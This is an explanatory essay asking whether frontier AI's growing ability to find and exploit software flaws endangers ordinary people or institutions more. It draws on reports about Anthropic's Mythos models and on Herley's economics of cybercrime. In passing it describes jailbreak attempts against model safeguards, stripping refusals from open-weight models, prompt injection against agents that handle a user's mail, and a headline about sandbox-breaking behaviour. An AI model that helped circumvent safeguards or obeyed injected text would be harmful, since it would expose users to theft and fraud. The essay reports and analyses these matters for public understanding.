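# Does frontier AI raise cyber risk mainly for ordinary people or for institutions?

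## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2025 the best of them have been able to find flaws in software and turn them into working break-ins, largely without human help. Some security specialists think this mainly endangers institutions, meaning organisations that hold many people's data or money or provide them a service, such as banks, hospitals, software makers and government agencies. Others think ordinary people with a phone and a bank account are losing a protection they used to have.

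The question reached the general public on 7 April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Phones and banks both run on that software, so a reader could fairly ask whether either was still safe. The same week, Daniel Blackford of the security firm Proofpoint said in Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that he did not think the average computer user needed to be "fundamentally worried", and that such people should worry far more about giving their passwords away. A month later, an analysis by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *How Claude's Mythos AI model may cause security issues for your money*, was much less reassuring.

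### The terms, on one phone

An ordinary individual is a private person with no special wealth, office or access that would make an attacker single them out. Ruth, an invented example, is a school secretary with a three-year-old phone, a modest bank account and a file at the local clinic.

The programmers of a picture app on her phone forgot to check the size written inside each picture file, so a file with a false size makes the app write data into memory it should never touch. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its makers meant to forbid. Her phone probably contains plenty of vulnerabilities, and nothing has happened to her yet. To harm her through this one, somebody has to build an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access. In this case, the exploit would be a doctored picture that takes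 over the app when she opens it. Many vulnerabilities never have a working exploit. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Yahoo and Facebook, told Michigan Public that "finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable." Phones and browsers also isolate programs from one another, so an attacker may need several exploits in a row.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix exists, whether or not the app's maker knows about it. Ruth can do very little about a zero-day, however careful she is. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, which is corrected code that reaches her phone as an update. If the patch comes out on the 1st of the month and Ruth puts off installing it until the 20th, her patch gap is nineteen days. Those days can be more dangerous than the ones before, because anyone can now compare the old code with the new and find the flaw.

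Phishing uses a deceptive message to try to make someone reveal a secret, open a file or send money. It doesn't require a flaw in the phone. Ruth might get a text that looks like one from a parcel company and asks for her card number to release a package. Spear phishing is tailored to the recipient, so the message might mention Ruth's school, her head teacher and an invoice she is expecting. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals files and demands payment. It could lock or steal the photographs on Ruth's phone or the records of every patient at her clinic, including hers.

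The parcel text is a scalable attack, meaning that its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Sending it to a million people costs nearly the same as sending it to a thousand. Reading up on Ruth's school takes an attacker an hour, and the next victim takes another hour, so this is a targeted attack, whose cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. An attacker who gets into Ruth's phone has only her photographs and messages. Turning that access into money the attacker can keep is a separate job, called monetization, and is often the hard part.

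### What the models can do, and who can use them

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The more telling detail for ordinary people is that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could also use it to get a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the model at the end of the day for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. The model could also build exploits for flaws that already had a patch but that many users had not yet fixed on their own machines. Ruth was in that position for nineteen days.

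Anthropic gave this model only to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The companies behind the software on most phones therefore had a head start. Such a programme does not directly reach organisations like a local clinic, which have to wait for their suppliers' patches and then install them. RTÉ also mentioned reports that Anthropic had looked into possible unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor.

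On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards sufficient. Separate AI systems, known as classifiers, now screen users' requests, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those that touch on cybersecurity. An outside bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would reliably get round the safeguards, and found none, though Anthropic added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with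 the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to the Glasswing partners.

A jailbreak technique soon prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. They were back by 1 July with a classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The basic division has remained in place since then. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, while the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*). On 9 November, Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2, again the same underlying model, for organisations that apply (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec,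 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Anthropic says its protection is as strong as before.

All of this depends on the model staying on its developer's computers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and remove its refusals. Stamos warned in April that once open-weight models caught up with closed ones, attackers would be able to ask them to write exploit code as well as find bugs.

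In July they still trailed the strongest models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The test used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, though its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

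Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, quickly narrowed the distance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, published in October, promised the model's full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them available for download on 5 November. The release can no longer be reversed. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, but Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, against 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version trained without the cuts reached 90.5%. Moonshot and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures don't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with the Mythos Preview of April, and Moonshot places it behind the best closed models. At one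 byte per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes, so a criminal would need rented servers rather than a laptop to run it.

Carlini and colleagues expect models like these to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. They say the period before then "may be tumultuous".

### How harm reaches a person

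One way to attack Ruth is through her devices and accounts, as with the doctored picture or a stranger who tries an old leaked password on her email. A model that finds and exploits flaws could affect her most directly this way.

Another route runs through her judgement. The parcel text works because Ruth believes it, and a fully patched phone will still deliver it. The attacker benefits here from a model's skill with language, so safeguards that block only exploit-writing would leave this route open. If Ruth lets an AI agent read her mail and pay her bills, an attacker can now try to deceive the agent instead, by putting text in front of it that is meant to make it act against her. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

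Harm can also come through the institutions that hold her data or serve her. Ransomware at the clinic can cancel her appointment and expose her medical history without anyone touching her phone, and she could not have prevented it. Anthropic's April announcement focused mostly on this kind of harm, to banking systems, medical records and power grids, and noted that attacks on a single hospital or school can put lives at risk.

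An attack by one route can make an attack by another easier. Records stolen from the clinic make a text to Ruth far more convincing, and a similar text to the clinic's receptionist may be how the thieves got in. The answer to "people or institutions?" therefore depends on whether we count who suffers the break-in, which is the clinic, or who ends up worse off, which may well be Ruth.

### Three measures that go by the name of risk

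People who argue about cyber risk may mean one person's chance of harm in a year, or how bad the harm is for someone it hits, or the total loss across a population. For losses in money, a simple product connects them:

total yearly loss = number of people × one person's yearly chance × average loss per victim

The figures below are invented, for a country of 100 million people, and serve only to show how far apart the measures can lie.

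| Invented harm | One person's yearly chance | Loss per victim | Victims per year | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit on a phone, savings stolen | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 1,000 | $20 million |
| Parcel-text scam | 1 in 200 | $400 | 500,000 | $200 million |
| Higher bank fees after an attack on the bank | 1 in 2 | $10 | 50 million | $500 million |

Ruth has a 0.5% chance of falling for the parcel text over the year, and she would be right to call that a low risk, but the country still loses $200 million to it. The bank fees are the largest cost in the table, yet hardly anyone would notice paying them. The phone exploit adds very little to the total but would be a disaster for the person it hit.

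Suppose AI makes the phone exploit ten times as common. One commentator could write that the danger to ordinary people has risen tenfold, another that it is 1 in 10,000 a year, and both would be correct. At that rate, Ruth has about a 1 in 200 chance of suffering the exploit at least once in fifty years. The national loss rises from $20 million to $200 million, the same as for the parcel scam, but in any one year Ruth is still fifty times more likely to fall for the scam than to suffer the exploit.

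The example also separates the size of a risk from the change in it. Blackford's advice about passwords concerns size, because it tells people which danger is biggest now. Whether frontier AI *raises* risk mainly for people or for institutions is a question about change, and a danger can grow fast while remaining small. Real totals also need careful reading. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it called the cost hard to estimate. That averages about $60 for each of the world's eight billion people, but almost nobody's actual losses in a year are close to the average. Some harms, such as a postponed surgery, can't be measured in dollars.

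### The two positions

On one view, frontier AI changes little for people like Ruth. Capable attackers could already find flaws in phones and browsers with enough effort, but they seldom thought a private person was worth it. Making flaws easier to find does not give them more to steal from her. Ordinary people are harmed mostly by stolen passwords and deception, which do not require sophisticated exploits. The new exposure therefore falls mainly on companies, hospitals, banks and governments, which hold more worth stealing and run sprawling old systems that they struggle to patch.

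The opposing view also starts from the effort an attack takes, but concludes that AI puts ordinary people at greater risk. Ruth was safe because an hour of a skilled criminal's time was worth more than anything he could take from her in that hour. If a model can do the same work for a few cents, targeted attacks become scalable and she loses that protection, even though she is no richer or more interesting a target than before. RTÉ suggested that cybercrime may be changing from a skills problem into a scale problem, though its examples were mostly banks and hospitals. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for a response from the whole of society as well as from organisations.

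A person can hold either view without doubting what the models can do. The views differ on whether Ruth was safe before because attackers had to put work into each victim, which a model can now do for them, or because of obstacles such as monetization, which a model may not remove.

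## Why most internet users escaped hacking before AI

Around 2010, some two billion people used the internet. Most of them neglected even basic precautions, and criminals had a growing range of attacks to choose from, yet ordinary users came to little harm. "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" asked Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* His fullest answer, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, was that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

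Minor harm is common, so the puzzle is why so few people suffer serious harm. In Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, a survey of 9,397 US adults in April 2025, 73% had experienced at least one of six kinds of online scam or attack, and 32% had in the past year. Only 21% had ever lost money, and 30% of those said the loss hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount, so about 6% of adults had ever had a loss that serious. Herley had no such figures when he began. As late as 2022, Breen, Herley and Redmiles wrote in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* that "we know surprisingly little" about how common and how severe cybercrime was. His premise seems right for serious financial harm but wrong for hacked accounts and fraudulent card charges, which many people have had.

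### One attacker, two billion users

Security textbooks often start with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works. Alice is therefore safe only if she blocks every possible attack. This is a sensible model for planning the defence of a central bank.

The assumption that each user faces a determined attacker can't hold for everyone. Even if the world had two million cybercriminals, which was Herley's generous assumption, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people could not each have their own attacker. The model also predicts far more damage than occurs, since nearly everyone has some weak point but most people get through the year unharmed.

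Suppose Ruth uses her dog's name as a password. Someone who targets only her needs just this one weak point, and can easily get into her account by learning the name. But according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The attacker has to research every user, and much of that work is wasted because many of them have no dog.

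### What an attack has to earn

Herley's first condition is that an attack must make money on average:

average gain per attack − cost per attack > 0

Hacking is profitable only if the average gain per attempt, counting failures, exceeds the cost of finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. For example, if an attacker spent $20 worth of time on each person, got into one account in fifty and took $600 from it, he would gain an average of $12 per attempt, for an average loss of $8 after costs.

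The condition matters because attacks have a cost, which Herley called "the principal brake on attacker effort". A script that finds dozens of victims today may find none tomorrow. People often talk about cybercrime as if attacks were free, but Herley replied that every target would then be under constant attack, and we'd be asking why there was so little spam.

Herley's second condition separates scalable attacks from targeted ones. A scalable attack has to meet it, where N is the number of victims:

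cost of attacking 2N people is far less than 2 × cost of attacking N

Worms and web pages that infect visitors through a browser flaw are scalable because they need little work on each victim. The "stuck in London" scam isn't, because a thief has to take over an account and talk the owner's friends into sending money to a supposedly stranded traveller. Herley thought most types of attack need this kind of work on each victim. It is also hard to send millions of messages without being noticed, so defenders block scalable attacks and rival criminals copy them.

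Writing an exploit is largely a one-time cost, which an attacker wants to spread over as many people as possible. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* makes this explicit in a simple formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to build than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers therefore mostly ignored rarely used software. They also treated all their victims alike because, as *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out, tailoring an attack to each person took a lot of human labour, which AI might reduce.

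A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he has to take much more from each. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeting works only where value is concentrated and visible. Because wealth is concentrated, most people have less than the average, and every hour spent on one of them lowers the attacker's return. Herley told a workshop that "non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

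### Finding the few worth attacking

Selecting victims is hard. Herley calls a person viable if the attack would succeed on them and the attacker could then turn the access into more money than the attack cost. The richest people in the world are easy to identify but not necessarily viable, because attacking them is no sure way to get their money. Ruth might be viable if she fell for the message, banked on the affected phone and had a bank that let the transfer through.

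An attacker who can't tell who is viable has to attack people at random. If 1% of them are viable, each success has to pay for 99 failures, so the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. To do better, he needs signs that he can observe cheaply, such as a person's job or postcode. Let d be the share of people who are viable and T the success rate the attacker needs. Herley's condition is then approximately:

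(how common the signs are among viable people) ÷ (how common they are among everyone else) ≥ T ÷ d

In his example, 1 user in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 success in 20. The signs must therefore be about 500 times more common among viable people than among everyone else (0.05 ÷ 0.0001; the exact ratio is 526). In a population of a million, 100 people are viable. Suppose all 100 show the signs. If more than 1,900 of the other 999,900 people (0.19%) show them too, fewer than 1 in 20 of the people the attacker picks will be viable. No postcode or job title is nearly that informative.

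Even when a single victim can pay for hundreds of failures, a criminal may need a success rate as high as one in 20 because he also has to avoid running out of money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considered an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first victim, even if the plan is profitable in the long run.

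*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* also contains a more dramatic example, and this one has a mistake in it. Signs that give an attacker a 90% chance of picking a viable person when 1 in 100 is viable are said to give only a 0.09% chance when 1 in 100,000 is. The calculation uses the same approximation, which multiplies the share of viable people by the ratio between the two groups, here called L:

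- At 1 in 100: L = 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90.
- At 1 in 100,000: chance = 90 × 0.00001 = 0.0009, or 0.09%.

This shortcut works only while the resulting chance is small, and 90% is not. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, signs with a ratio of 90 would give the attacker a 48% chance. In odds form, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact answer. The odds after seeing the signs equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio L. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1.

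- At 1 in 100, the odds before are 1 to 99, so 9 = L ÷ 99 and L = 891.
- At 1 in 100,000, the odds before are 1 to 99,999, so the odds after are 891 ÷ 99,999 = 0.00891.
- The chance is 0.00891 ÷ 1.00891 = 0.0088, or about 0.9%.

For example, suppose 89.1% of viable people show the signs and 0.1% of everyone else does, which gives the ratio of 891.

| In a population of 10 million | 1 in 100 viable | 1 in 100,000 viable |
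|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100,000 | 100 |
| Viable people who show the signs | 89,100 | 89 |
| Other people who show the signs | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a person with the signs is viable | 90% | 0.9% |

The attacker's chance of success is therefore about 1 in 113, ten times better than Herley's figure. Herley's general point still holds, because signs that seemed to make success almost certain leave only a small chance of it, and an attacker who needs 1 success in 20 attempts still loses money. But an attacker who needs only 1 in 150 would make money, whereas by Herley's published figure he would lose it. How many failures he can afford depends on the cost of each attempt, which AI may also change.

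When viable people become rarer, the number of victims falls even faster. In one of Herley's models, the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one nine times out of ten, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If 1 person in 10 is viable, his most profitable strategy victimizes 8.2% of the population. If 1 in 100 is viable, it victimizes 0.34%, about 24 times fewer. Herley then imagined 10,000 different attacks, each of which works on a different 1 person in 10,000. Everybody is vulnerable to one of them, but fewer than 1% become victims. Ruth's old password or her missing update could be a real weakness, and she could still escape because attackers have no easy way to work out which weakness is hers.

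These results come from a model with assumed bell curves, and Herley said that hardly anyone had studied how criminals choose their victims. He did offer one piece of evidence from real scams. In a catalogue of emails promising a share of a hidden fortune, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country was already well known for this fraud. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but writing back to the people who answer takes a lot of work. A story that most readers find ridiculous leaves the scammer with the few who may pay, so he doesn't have to find them himself.

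### Turning access into money

Suppose a thief gets past all this and has the password to Ruth's bank account. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that he still has most of the work to do. He needs a transfer that the bank can't reverse and the police can't trace.

Their argument starts with US rules that oblige banks to refund customers for transfers they did not authorise. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send their savings to a secret account of their own, report a theft and collect the refund. To survive, a bank therefore has to keep password-only transfers reversible. Before it releases money irreversibly, it has to ask for a signature and identity papers at a counter, or a card and PIN in front of a camera.

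Thieves get round this with a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and passes it on. Many mules believe they have a work-from-home job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule now owes $8,100, the same amount the thief gained. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss. So this crime does rob ordinary people, probably including some of the poorest, but usually not the person whose password the thief stole.

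A money mule, someone who receives stolen money and forwards it to the thief, is good for one or two transfers before the bank steps in, and recruiting the next one takes persuasion. Passwords are far easier to get. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate, using them all would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules, not of stealing passwords, is what limits online fraud.

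Prices on criminal markets also suggest that hacked accounts and computers were hard to profit from. Sellers offered the passwords to accounts holding $10 million for $500, which would make little sense if the accounts were easy to empty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers saw only the advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale. Better evidence is the going rate for infected computers in rich countries, which Herley put at $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents for full control of each machine.

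Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if criminals have more stolen passwords than their money mules can handle, stealing fewer passwords may not reduce the harm. By the same reasoning, stealing more may not increase it.

### What has changed since the 2010s

The argument about mules depends on a bank being able to take the money back. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) calculates the criminal's profit by adding up the ransoms paid, then subtracting the cost of handling each one and the fixed cost of running the malware. A victim pays if the ransom is no more than the files are worth to her, adjusted for how much she trusts the criminal to return them. Nobody would buy Ruth's photographs, but she might pay $300 to get them back. In Pew's survey, 10% of US adults said that ransomware had blocked their computer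 until they paid. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as "another possible strategy" that works best on people without backups.

Cryptocurrency made such ransoms much easier to collect, since no bank can reverse the payment. It also created an asset to which the 2011 argument does not apply. If Ruth keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet on her phone, a thief who copies the secret key can transfer the coins irreversibly and without a mule. The old obstacles still apply to her bank account.

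Instant payments have weakened those obstacles too. In the early 2010s, banks often had time to reverse fraudulent transfers. When thieves took $2 million from Global Title Services, an American company, reversals recovered $1.8 million. An instant payment arrives within seconds and is generally final, so a mule can pass the money on before anyone notices. The US Federal Reserve launched its instant payment service, FedNow, in 2023. The ABA Banking Journal reported in December 2026 that a new rule lets banks use it, through intermediaries, for cross-border payments. The thief still needs an account to receive the money. But if he can persuade Ruth to send it herself, he doesn't need her password, and Florêncio and Herley's argument about unauthorised transfers no longer applies.

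Even so, cashing out remains a bottleneck. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes accounts and web traffic as cheap for criminals, but ways of cashing out as scarce, slow to expand and subject to identity checks. Much of the evidence for this is old, including a finding that a handful of banks processed most purchases from spam advertisements. On balance, extortion and cryptocurrency theft have become much easier to turn into money since Herley wrote, while the difficulty of emptying a stranger's bank account with a stolen password has changed less.

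### Attackers who don't want money

Herley limited his account to criminals who seek a profit, and one of his own examples shows why that limit matters. Hackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank. Herley thought they would have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had. He may well be right, but they did Honan serious harm without seeking a profit.

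None of the obstacles above applies to a stalker or an abusive partner. He has already chosen his victim, he knows her dog's name and perhaps her phone's passcode, and he doesn't need to turn anything into cash. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, estimated that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced stalking in the year to March 2026, and 9.6% experienced domestic abuse, though much of this involves no hacking. *Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) found that 16.2% of 5,001 US adults said someone had stalked them online at some time, and 24% said they had had personal relationships with people who tried to harm them. For these people, the textbook picture of Alice and a persistent attacker, Mallory, is fairly accurate.

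States don't need to profit from hacking, and can spend far more on reading a dissident's messages than any thief could earn from them. They seldom have a reason to target a school secretary like Ruth. She has more to fear from a vengeful former partner, and if he never broke into her phone, it was probably because he didn't know how.

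## The argument that cheaper bug-finding changes little for individuals

Unlike Ruth's former partner, most attackers want money, and few would earn enough from Ruth to justify the work, so AI that finds software flaws faster may seem to change little for her. Several academics reacted calmly to the news of Claude Mythos Preview. Ahmad (2026), a cybersecurity researcher at West Virginia University, considered its abilities impressive but not a "radical departure". Rachel Greenstadt of New York University considered the risk real but not unprecedented, and in NYU's *The New AI Model That Could Steal Your Life Savings* she rejected the idea "that the sky is falling". WashU (2026) reports that the advance did not surprise Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis.

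Combined with the economics of crime, the calm view comes to an argument in four steps:

1. With enough effort, skilled attackers could already find many flaws in phones, browsers and other common software.
2. They seldom spent a new flaw on an ordinary person.
3. A shortage of flaws was therefore not what limited the harm to ordinary people.
4. A larger supply of flaws will therefore raise their risk only modestly.

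Premises 1 and 2 are about the past, so they can be checked against evidence. Premise 3 is an inference, and most of the disagreement is about whether it follows.

### Could people already find these flaws?

The best support for premise 1 comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it hadn't seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". It also points out that no human team could have found 271 of them so fast.

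Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, responds in its blog post *Mythos* to people who say that humans can find such flaws too: "But humans didn't." It adds that a flaw from twenty years ago is much harder to find than one from yesterday. Carlini and colleagues describe two old flaws. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had one for 27 years that let an attacker crash machines over the network. FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service uses, had one for 16 years, even though researchers had fed it millions of random video files to try to make it crash. Neither flaw would do much harm to an individual like Ruth, because crashing a server steals nothing from her, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

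Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. A government could have paid specialists far more to read the same code, but people tend to skip files they assume somebody has checked.

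Earlier AI models were already good at finding bugs. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect the amount spent on the search as well as a much better model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

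In a test on curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those earlier tools. A test on one program with very few bugs can't show how Mythos would perform on buggier software, but it is evidence against the idea that only Mythos could find the bugs that earlier tools missed.

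Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but it saw an advantage in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These improvements save a lot of human work, because until recently software projects knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) recalls. Attackers also have to deal with false alarms, and a model that can check its own findings reduces their need for an expert.

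So premise 1 is broadly right. The flaws already existed, and skilled people could find many of them if they were willing to spend the time or their employers were willing to pay for it.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

The larger change was in exploitation. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times.

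This was easier than attacking a real browser. The test version lacked Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had also fixed all the flaws in the next version, so attacks using them would have failed on an up-to-date browser. Both models faced the same test, so the comparison still shows how far the model's skill had advanced.

Another of Anthropic's experiments measured both skills at once. Each model had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, only a little more than twice as many, but it also took complete control of ten fully patched programs,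 which Opus 4.6 never did.

Mythos Preview's success varied by system. On FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, it found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. On Linux, whose core also runs Android phones, it could not break in over the network even after several thousand scans, but it built nearly a dozen exploits that gave full control to someone who already had limited access. It also found ways to take full control of smartphones through their firmware, the built-in low-level software, and a way to bypass one phone's lock screen. The bypass might be very useful to a former partner who can pick up Ruth's phone, but not to a thief on another continent.

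People still chose the programs, supplied the instructions and had contractors check the serious findings before reporting them. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. For most flaws, including the one in FreeBSD, nobody helped the model after the first request. But for the most alarming browser attacks, the model found and combined the flaws by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the result more dangerous. One of these attacks let a malicious web page read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Another let a web page write to the core of the operating system as soon as somebody visited the page.

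Epoch AI found a real jump in AI's ability to exploit software flaws. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, though the uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported "a step up over previous frontier models".

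These results show that the word "flaws" in premise 3 is ambiguous. It can mean vulnerabilities or working exploits, and a thief needs an exploit. Before 2026, attackers may have had access to plenty of vulnerabilities but too few exploits, and the new model's largest improvement was in producing exploits.

### Why phone exploits went to spies

For years, iPhone hacking fit Premise 2 well. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), attackers used sophisticated iPhone exploits "sparingly against a narrow set of high-value targets". Surveillance companies sold the tools, and their customers used them to spy on selected people.

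Price was one reason. Taking over a modern phone usually requires a chain of exploits, each defeating a different protection. Carlini and colleagues say a skilled researcher has typically needed days to weeks to build an exploit for a single flaw, even when the maker had already published the fix. Finding an unknown flaw takes additional work, which the buyer also pays for.

Secrecy was the other reason. Each phone an attacker breaks into gives someone a chance to notice the attack. Once the maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on every phone that gets the update, so an attacker who uses it on a million people is likely to lose it quickly.

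An example with invented numbers shows how these two reasons work together. Suppose a chain costs $2 million and each use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery. It will last for 1,000 phones on average, at $2,000 per phone. An intelligence service might pay that to read a dissident's messages. If only one phone in fifty contained anything a thief could steal, he would have to take $100,000 from that phone to break even.

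Once the maker has repaired the flaws, the chain no longer works on a minister with an updated phone, so spies will pay less for it, and there is little secrecy left to protect. But it still works on anyone who hasn't updated, so it now makes sense to sell it cheaply to someone who will use it on everybody.

### Coruna and DarkSword

Something like this seems to have happened with Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits arranged in five chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows it through three owners in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. By summer, suspected Russian spies had hidden it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, it was on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones wherever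 they were.

The last group wanted money. Its software searched the phone's notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and had add-ons for stealing from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. A backup phrase is a list of words that restores a wallet, so whoever reads it can take the coins, and no bank can return them.

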